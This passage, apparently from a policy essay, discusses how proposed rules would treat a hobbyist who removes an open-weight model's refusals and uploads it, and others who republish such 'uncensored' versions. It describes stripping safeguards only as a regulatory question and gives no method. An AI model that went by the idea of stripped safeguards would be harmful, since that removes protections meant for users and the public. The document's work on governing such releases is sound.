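If the rules cover A, the hobbyist who removes its refusals would have duties under the second question, however little compute the change took. Because anyone could download the uploaded model, it would not be in a restricted environment, so the hobbyist would have to show that A is acceptably safe without its refusals. Few hobbyists could afford such an assessment, but A's developer might have published one. The hobbyist could rely on it if the developer had found that A adds little danger even in the worst case. If the developer had found serious dangers, the upload would break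 the rules.

A third person might then compress the hobbyist's version and upload it again. This person would pass a literal reading of the second question, because the hobbyist had already removed the safeguards. The third question should still apply to anyone who knew what they were compressing, and it is hard to claim not to have known when the model's page has "uncensored" in its title. It would be simpler to apply the second question to the model's whole lineage, so that anyone who knowingly republishes a model without its original safeguards has the same duties as the person who removed them.
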